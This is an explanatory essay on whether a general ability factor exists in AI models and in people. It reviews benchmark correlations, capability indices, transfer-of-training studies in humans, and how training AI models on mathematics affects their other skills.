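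To correct for date, Krakauer predicted each model's score from its release date and analysed how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. The average correlation among the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounted for only part of the general factor.

A model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values in it, is harder to study because companies rarely publish it for their best models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed how 4,395 open models of known size scored on 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking shuffled objects. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

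Kearns argues that the largest factors in the 2023 and 2024 studies were mainly stand-ins for model size, but the thesis supports this only in part. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors accounted for together. Kearns's preferred statistical model includes size and also allows scores to level off near the top and bottom of the scale. In this model, two factors replaced the large one, explaining 41% and 36%. A version that allowed for levelling off but ignored size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so including size doesn't seem to have caused the change. The statistical models also let the factors correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them, as g is above Thurstone's primary abilities.

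Correcting for size or date can also remove too much. If training a larger model gives it more general ability, removing the effect of size also removes real differences in that ability. The corrected figures show how closely skills correlate among models of similar size or age, but not how much of the original correlation was spurious.

None of these studies controlled for shared training data. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores on different benchmarks could rise together without any shared mechanism. A company that collects twice as much text will probably get more text about both law and chemistry, and its model may improve at both simply because it was trained on more of each.

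### One scale for models and benchmarks

A benchmark is useful only for a few years, or sometimes a few months, before the best models reach the top score. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

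predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, is high if the questions are similarly hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot.

This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

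| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 50% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2 points above that difficulty, or 2. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 2 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which must be 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and that the old model would score 2% on the hard one.

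With real data, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them, so a score, like an IQ, has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

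The index is less precise when a model scores near the top of the hardest tests. The online post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would locate a model to within about 0.75 points on the index, while a score of 95% would locate it only to within about 4 points.

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one number could describe a model, and they acknowledge that it can't do so fully. Their method would give every AI system a single number even if there were no general ability, so those numbers don't prove that there is one. The accuracy of the method's predictions is better evidence. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini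 models did the reverse.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores differ once general capability is accounted for. The first component of the scores accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This second component is the "Claudiness" of the title. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

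The author suggests two explanations for the general dimension, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund work on all of them.

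Claudiness, the second component, is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak because the component was barely significant and because the author filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which could strengthen or blur patterns.

Epoch later calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected for a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, Claude models have had a higher index for software engineering than their general index. Their mathematics index used to be lower than their general index, but was within a point of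 it for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This may be because Anthropic put more work into mathematics or because improvements elsewhere spread to it, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The separate indices also can't be used to compare how fast AI is improving at mathematics and at software engineering, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

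### Rating what each task demands

Factor analysis and the Epoch index are both calculated from scores, so adding new models or benchmarks can change the results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start instead from the content of each question. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover logical reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge and understanding other people's minds, among other demands.

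One of their examples is a classic test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. To work out where Sally will look, one has to understand that she still believes the marble is in the basket. This question might rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way, following written instructions that people can also apply. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing totals would wrongly predict success, because the model's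 abilities add up to 9 and the question's demands to only 5.

Two of the 18 scales describe things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One is volume. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no better arithmetic. The other is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised the answer to a common one.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure needs a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be 80% accurate. More impressively, Zhou and colleagues' predictions were better than those of other automatic methods, especially on benchmarks that the predictor had not seen.

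The profiles also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the two require very different amounts of logic, abstraction and knowledge. Different abilities also responded to different changes. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason at length improved logic, learning and, more surprisingly, understanding of other people.

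ADeLe shows that a model's profile across 18 scales can predict failures that an average score hides, but it doesn't settle how many abilities the model has. People chose the scales, partly from theories of human psychology, and ratings on different scales are moderately correlated because a question that is hard in one way is often hard in others too.

### Right once, or right every time

A model can also perform unevenly on a single kind of task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked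 each question in a group four times.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table gives results for four of the 18 models, including the stricter measure for two kinds of question.

| Model | One try | 16 in a row | 16 in a row: mathematics and rule-following | 16 in a row: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
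| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

On one try, GPT-6.2 Astra was less than seven points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but on the stricter measure it was 29 points ahead. Small error rates compound quickly over repeated answers. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The top models did better than this because their errors weren't independent. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

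These failures mostly seem to come from particular questions rather than a missing ability. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had only one troublesome question, and the models answered the other three correctly every time. A model that couldn't count objects should fail all four counting questions in a group. Different models also often failed the same question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same one wrong.

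Models fail more often on this benchmark than on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on one try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are.

However, people and models were weakest in different areas. In a larger set of questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. So the same model can seem far more capable than people on a benchmark that is mostly mathematics, and less capable on one that is mostly pictures.

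Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Raven's matrices, a fairly good test of g in people. They tested up to ten models on a version with pictures, and the scores correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good test of g in people also measures the general factor in models.

### From many models to one

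The general factor in benchmark scores describes how models differ from one another. It can help predict how a model will do on a new benchmark if that benchmark resembles the old ones. But the factor need not correspond to any part, or even any property, of an individual model. In the earlier example of phones with fixed programs, program quality would correlate strongly across phones if some makers spent more than others on all their programs, even if the programs had nothing in common.

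Dhar and colleagues use the term "realism" for the assumption that a single inner trait called intelligence explains broad performance. They argue that one can measure how many tasks a model does well without assuming this. They are right about measurement, but the assumption still matters for prediction. If a model has such a trait, improving that trait should help with tasks that nobody trained the model to do.

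Researchers can learn more about a model's abilities by altering it and seeing which scores change than by comparing it with other models. Kelly and colleagues did something similar by running models with different amounts of reasoning. Among their 18 models, the ones that were more reliable at mathematics and rule-following were generally more reliable at vision too. But when they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for 16 correct answers in a row fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rule-following, and only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Two skills that are correlated across models can therefore depend on different things within a single model.

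## When people train one skill, do their other skills improve?

Correlations between abilities don't show whether practising one improves another, so psychologists have tested this directly since 1901. In most of their experiments, people improved mainly at the tasks they had practised and at similar ones.

### Identical elements

Around 1900, many teachers believed that Latin and geometry trained the mind in general, so that a pupil who learned to concentrate on Latin verbs would concentrate better on everything. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested this idea on much simpler skills. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. After long practice, they estimated the areas of other shapes, such as triangles and circles. All but one had improved more on shapes like those they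 had practised on. In another experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both e and s, then looked for other kinds of words.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that words like "attention" and "observation" cover many separate habits. In their view, practice on one task helps with another only if the two have identical elements. For example, someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that memory to judge the size of a triangle. The one person who judged new shapes as well as the practised ones had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it, a habit that works for any shape.

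Even a large improvement can be limited to the task a person practised. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who practised repeating lists of digits until he could remember 79 of them, instead of the usual seven or so. He did this partly by turning groups of digits into running times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. According to the National Academies, he could still remember only about seven letters.

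The theory's weakness is that "element" is vague. Whenever practice carries over, supporters can say afterwards that the tasks must have shared an element. To test the theory, researchers must list the shared elements before they run the experiment.

### The general and the tumour

People can also fail to use something they know because they don't notice that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

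Some students had first memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. This table combines results from two of the experiments.

| What the students had read | Students | Solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
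| The fortress story and two unrelated stories | 15 | 20% |
| The same stories, plus a hint that one of them might help | 12 | 92% |

The groups were small, but later experiments followed the same pattern. Pedone (2001) gives typical figures: about 10% of students solve the problem with no story, 30% with a story, and another 50% after a hint. Students could apply the general's plan to medicine, but most didn't think to do so without the hint. Forgetting doesn't explain this, since students with and without the hint remembered the story equally well.

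Comparing examples can help people see a general principle. Needham and Begg (1991) report that in a later experiment by Gick and Holyoak, students who read two similar stories often applied the idea to a problem without a hint. But this benefit disappeared when other researchers had a new experimenter present the problem in a different ink and typeface.

### Nine kinds of distance

If changing the experimenter and typeface can affect transfer, "far" transfer can't just mean transfer to a different subject. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci list nine ways transfer can vary. Three concern what people learn, and six concern where and when they use it.

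| Dimension | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle |
| Change in performance | Working faster, making fewer errors or choosing a better method |
| Demands on memory | Carrying out a method on request or thinking of it unprompted |
| Subject | Military strategy or medicine |
| Place | The classroom or home |
| Time | Minutes later or years later |
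| Purpose | Schoolwork or play |
| Social setting | Alone or in a group |
| Form | Written or spoken |

The tumour problem is far from the fortress story in subject but close to it in place and time. Barnett and Ceci think this complexity makes it a mistake to look for one average size of far transfer. They conclude that there is good evidence of transfer under some conditions, and that researchers have not yet tested other important conditions.

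### Training working memory

Working memory seemed promising to train because people use it in many tasks. *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) reports that working memory and fluid ability share about half their variance. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* explains the reasoning behind the training studies: if differences in working memory cause differences in intelligence, improving working memory should also improve intelligence.

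Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that people's fluid intelligence improved after they practised a task called dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day. A person doing the task hears a series of letters while a square changes position on a screen, and has to say when the letter or the position matches the one n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match. The computer raises n as the person improves. Groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and the researchers reported larger gains in fluid intelligence with more training.

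Redick and colleagues found several problems with that study. The groups were tiny, some with only seven or eight people. The groups took different reasoning tests under different time limits, yet the main result combined their scores. Two of the four training groups did not gain significantly more than people with no training.

In one experiment, 24 young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 practised finding a letter in a crowded display, and 20 did not train. Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of 17 other tests, including reasoning, memory and multitasking. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports the same outcome from a similar experiment. The study could have detected a medium or large effect, but might have missed a small one.

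### Why the comparison group matters

Most people do better on a test the second time they take it, so researchers compare those who trained with a control group who didn't. A passive control group just takes the tests twice, while an active one also practises something equally demanding that shouldn't improve the ability being tested. An active group is a better comparison because people who have spent weeks practising anything may try harder on the second test or expect to do better.

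Suppose retaking a reasoning test adds 3 points, expecting to improve adds another 4, and the training does nothing. People who trained gain 7 points and a passive control group gains 3, so the training appears to add 4 points. An active control group, which also expects to improve, gains 7 as well, which shows that the training had no effect.

Redick and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme that found this pattern in tests of non-verbal ability.

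| Control group | Comparisons | Average benefit of training |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 12 | 0.38 standard deviations |
| Active | 10 | 0.00 standard deviations |

On an IQ scale, 0.38 standard deviations is nearly six points. People can believe that training has helped when it hasn't. In Redick and colleagues' experiment, ten of the 23 dual n-back trainees who answered a survey said that taking part had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 other participants.

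Expectations may not explain the whole difference between 0.38 and zero. Redick and colleagues' trainees didn't outperform even the passive group, despite believing they had improved. Teixeira-Santos and colleagues reviewed studies of healthy older adults and found that the type of control group made no clear difference. Studies with passive groups may also have been weaker in other ways.

Larger reviews agree that the benefits are mostly narrow:

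- Melby-Lervag, Redick and Hulme, in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016), combined 87 publications. They found improvements on other memory tests straight after training, but no convincing evidence of wider benefits.
- Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that children improved more on memory tests the more closely these resembled the training.
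- Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, combined 50 studies of a commercial training programme and found consistently near-zero effects on far-transfer measures of cognitive ability.

Anna Soveri and colleagues' review of n-back training was slightly more positive. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout*, people improved a great deal on other n-back tasks, a little on fluid ability, and no more than that on different kinds of working-memory test. This suggests that they had mainly learned how to do n-back tasks.

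In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of cognitive training. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, average far transfer was zero. Their analysis also partly answers Barnett and Ceci's objection. If training produced real gains under some conditions, results should have varied between studies more than chance would produce, but after the corrections there was no such extra variation.

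### The ACTIVE trial

The best evidence for lasting benefits comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that began in the late 1990s with 2,832 people aged 65 and over. The researchers randomly assigned them to train memory, reasoning or speed, or to have no training. Each course had ten sessions of about an hour. In speed training, people identified an object in the middle of a screen while locating another near the edge, and the images appeared for shorter and shorter times.

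In 2002 Karlene Ball and colleagues reported that courses in memory, reasoning and speed each improved the ability they trained but not the other two. Immediately after the course, 87% of the speed group had clearly improved at speed, 74% of the reasoning group at reasoning, and 26% of the memory group at memory. Ten years later, people who had trained reasoning or speed were still better at that ability than people with no training. All three groups also reported less difficulty with everyday tasks such as preparing meals and managing money, but they knew they had been trained, which may have affected their answers.

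A follow-up published in February 2026 found a different kind of possible benefit, a lower rate of dementia diagnosis. Norma Coe and colleagues used the medical insurance records of 2,021 participants to see who was diagnosed with dementia over 20 years. Some participants had taken extra "booster" sessions one and three years after the course. Among those who had speed training with boosters, 40% were diagnosed, compared with 49% of those who had no training. Allowing for time, their rate of diagnosis was 25% lower. Speed training without boosters didn't reduce the rate significantly, nor did memory or reasoning training.

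This result is promising but uncertain. The researchers compared several groups, so one could have differed by chance. They also offered boosters only to people who had attended at least eight of the ten original sessions, and these people may already have been healthier. But the same rule applied to the memory and reasoning groups, whose boosters made no clear difference. Even if speed training delays dementia, it may do so by protecting the brain from disease, which would not mean that it improves reasoning.

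### Chess and music

Chess and music lessons last longer than most computer-based training and involve a wider range of skills. Good chess players score somewhat higher than others on mental tests. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid ability. But this could be because people with higher fluid ability learn chess faster or are more likely to keep playing.

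Experiments with chess lessons in schools have given mixed results. In 2016, Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, but hardly any of the studies had an active control group. In the same year, John Jerrim and colleagues reported on a trial with about 4,000 pupils in 100 English primary schools. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had learned chess were no better at mathematics than the others. An earlier benefit might have faded by then, but a temporary benefit would be much less than people usually hope for from chess lessons.

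The evidence on music is more disputed. In 2004 Glenn Schellenberg randomly assigned 144 six-year-olds to a year of keyboard, singing or drama lessons, or to no lessons. Those who had music lessons gained an average of 7.0 IQ points, and the others gained 4.3. In 2020 Sala and Gobet combined many studies of music training and concluded that it had no effect on general cognition in studies that used active control groups or random assignment.

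In *Near and far transfer*, Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the same data and found a significant benefit. They object that Sala and Gobet left out tests close to what the music pupils had practised, but kept tests close to what the active control groups had practised. This could make music training look less effective than it is. For instance, a reading test will favour children in a control group who had extra reading lessons. Bigand and Tillmann agree that far transfer is rare, so the dispute is about whether music is an exception.

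### A year of school

School is a much larger intervention than any of these. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people to estimate how much an extra year of education raises IQ. Simply comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate the effect, because people with higher scores tend to stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used three kinds of studies.

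| Comparison | Average gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a change in the law that made pupils stay longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The third method works because a child born a day before the cut-off starts school a year earlier than one born a day after. If both take a test on the same day, they are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of school. The gains found with this method are probably larger partly because the children are young and take the test soon after the lessons, while the other two methods mostly measure what remains years later.

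The gains from schooling appeared in every broad category of ability that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob studied, and they lasted into old age. This is the strongest evidence that learning can raise scores on a wide range of mental tests. Each extra year of school may add less than the one before, so twelve years may not add twelve times as much as one.

Education may raise intelligence test scores without raising g. In 2015 Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. If education had worked through g, people with more education should have gained most on the tests most closely related to g. A statistical model in which education improved particular skills directly, without changing g, fitted the results better. The study covered only one group of people, who were not randomly assigned to stay in school. But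 the result is plausible, because schools teach dozens of skills, which together could raise scores on many tests.

### Arithmetic in markets and classrooms

If school teaches particular skills, pupils may struggle to use them elsewhere. *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studied this in India, where many children work in markets and also go to school.

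Researchers in Kolkata posed as customers and bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 children. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees in change. At least 95% of the children got each transaction right when allowed a second try after a mistake, and they mostly did the arithmetic in their heads.

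The researchers then gave the children ordinary school problems. Only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Asking the questions aloud didn't help, so the cause wasn't trouble with reading or writing. About half could solve market problems with unfamiliar goods and prices, so they hadn't just memorised prices.

A second study, in Delhi, compared 400 children who worked in markets with 200 pupils from nearby schools who had almost no experience of selling. A third study gave new groups of children harder tests and no paper for the market problems.

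| Task | Market children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Written division (second study) | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division (third study) | 45% | 59% |
| Correct change in a real or pretend market (third study) | 85% | 10% |
| Market word problem (third study) | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem, a boy takes 200 rupees to the market, where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left. He spends 45 + 18 rupees, so the answer is 137. The school children were used to this type of question, and the market children were used to the activity it described. The school children still did far worse, so playing shop for the first time can't fully explain their difficulty in the pretend market.

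Market children often broke a hard problem into easier ones, for example working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. School children relied on paper, and some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down 24 eight times and adding. Written methods gave the right answer to a single problem if the children had enough time, but were too slow for a customer who wanted several steps done at once.

Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying market children for correct answers made no difference, and putting them at ease reduced their stress without improving their subtraction. Gifts for correct answers didn't help the school children. Hints about rounding, or about imagining an abstract sum as a purchase, helped neither group much. A hint was enough for most students to solve the tumour problem, perhaps because using an arithmetic method takes practice as well as noticing that it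 applies.

The study did not randomly assign children to work or school, and the school children in Delhi had completed about one more grade on average. The researchers also accepted slightly rounded prices, as customers do, which made the market sums a little easier. Some skill may also have carried over, because market children did somewhat better on spoken sums about something concrete (72%) than on abstract ones (64%).

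The best evidence against substantial transfer comes from comparing the working children with other Indian children. About 29% of fifth-grade pupils in rural West Bengal could do similar division, close to the 32% of market children in Kolkata. In Delhi, the figures were 18% in an earlier city survey and 15% among the market children. So years of daily mental arithmetic don't seem to have made these children much better than others at school arithmetic. School didn't seem to help with market arithmetic either. Working children who were still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the market word problem.

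### Why related abilities can fail to improve together

As with strength, different abilities can correlate across people because of shared causes, such as health and schooling, that practising one task doesn't change. So skills as similar as market and school arithmetic can develop separately, even though much less similar abilities correlate.

In the earlier one-factor model, matrices had a loading of 0.7 and vocabulary 0.8. Suppose practising matrices raises someone's score on them by half a standard deviation. If the whole gain came from g, then g must have risen by 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71 standard deviations, and vocabulary should rise by 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57. If the person has only learned tricks for solving matrices, only the part of the score specific to that test rises, and vocabulary stays the same. Most results of memory training look like the second case. For example, in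 *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found improvements on similar memory tasks with different materials, but not in fluid ability.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of practice can raise g, but weaker evidence against mutualism, the theory that improving one ability helps improve others over the years. A child who learns to read can use books to learn history and science, and a 20-session experiment would not detect a benefit that builds up so slowly.

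Practice at one task might also help people learn another faster. Thorndike and Woodworth raised this possibility in 1901, noting that they had measured how well people did a new task, not how quickly they improved at it. In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson tested the idea with computer text editors. People who had learned one editor learned a similar one much more quickly, but the benefit was smaller when the new editor worked differently. In this experiment, too, the benefit depended on how much the tasks shared, and Singley and Anderson could largely predict it by counting the steps the editors had in common. This gave "identical elements" a more precise meaning.

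## When an AI model is trained on one kind of task, does it improve at others?

AI models allow cleaner experiments on transfer than people do. Researchers can make identical copies of a model, train each copy on different data and give all of them the same tests. Because the copies start with the same abilities, the results aren't skewed by differences in schooling or eagerness to please the experimenter, as they can be in studies of people. Taking a test also doesn't change a saved copy, so researchers don't have to correct for practice effects.

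In most of these experiments, training on one kind of reasoning also improved some others. But training sometimes damaged other abilities, and part of the apparent transfer has a simpler explanation than better reasoning.

### What can look like transfer

If a model trains on logic puzzles and then does better at chemistry, it may just have become better at using chemistry that was already in its pretraining data. Companies rarely publish that data, so outsiders usually have to infer what it contains from indirect signs. In 2025 Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems. The model reproduced the rest word for word about 55% of the time, which would be very unlikely unless the questions were in its training data. It never did this on problems published after its release.

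The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained that model with reinforcement learning, using random rewards as a control. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29 points, but random rewards raised it by 21. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had. Models from other companies gained little or nothing from random rewards.

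A model can also score higher by learning how to present its answers. Many benchmarks use a program that looks for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box at the end. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems but puts only a quarter of its correct answers in the box, so it scores 20%. Training on any subject that teaches it to use the box could raise its score to 80%, even if its reasoning stays the same.

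*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples to mathematical statements raised a small model's MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 83% to 88%. GSM8K left less room for improvement, but its 5-point gain is better evidence of transfer because the original model already presented its GSM8K answers correctly, while the 52-point gain on MATH-500 may partly reflect better answer presentation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores.

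### Training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used only mathematics questions to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had been pretrained but not trained further. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's worked solutions and trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

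| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

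Reinforcement learning improved every score, while fine-tuning improved some and badly damaged others. Some of these changes probably reflect how the models formatted their answers more than their ability. The last benchmark asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program couldn't find most of the answers. The original model's 10.7% on planning is also lower than guessing should score.

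Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the gain divided by the original score. With reinforcement learning, the index for other reasoning tasks was about 80, close to the 100 that would mean they improved as much as mathematics, but most of this came from a planning benchmark. The planning score started so low that its relative gain was 511%, compared with 35% for science, 37% for programming and 7% for medical questions. Without that benchmark, the index would be only about 15. The gains in science and programming are still good evidence of modest transfer.

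### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Huan and colleagues' results fitted the popular slogan that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Later experiments show that the difference between the two methods depends heavily on how researchers do the fine-tuning.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same original model on 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they also found large gains in mathematics and weak or negative transfer to other tasks. When they continued for eight passes, scores in programming, science and following instructions often fell at first, then recovered and rose above the original level. Stopping early would have missed this transfer. During the dip, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, and its answers became shorter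 as it improved.

The content of the solutions mattered as well. The table shows scores after training on different data, including a number game called Countdown.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with all the reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
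| The same problems, with final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems, with human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with all the reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on solutions that showed all the reasoning, including false starts, checks and changes of method, produced far more transfer than training on tidy solutions to the same problems. The model therefore seems to have learned a way of working as well as some mathematics. Transfer also went in the other direction, as fine-tuning on programming problems raised the competition mathematics score to 60.3%, almost as high as fine-tuning on mathematics did.

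The usual comparison is also unfair because a model in reinforcement learning typically makes several attempts at each question, while the fine-tuned copy sees only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average on twelve general reasoning benchmarks from 33.8% to 43.8%. Fine-tuning with one solution per question did worse, but with about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of attempts in reinforcement learning, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. With the best mixture of sources, it did better.

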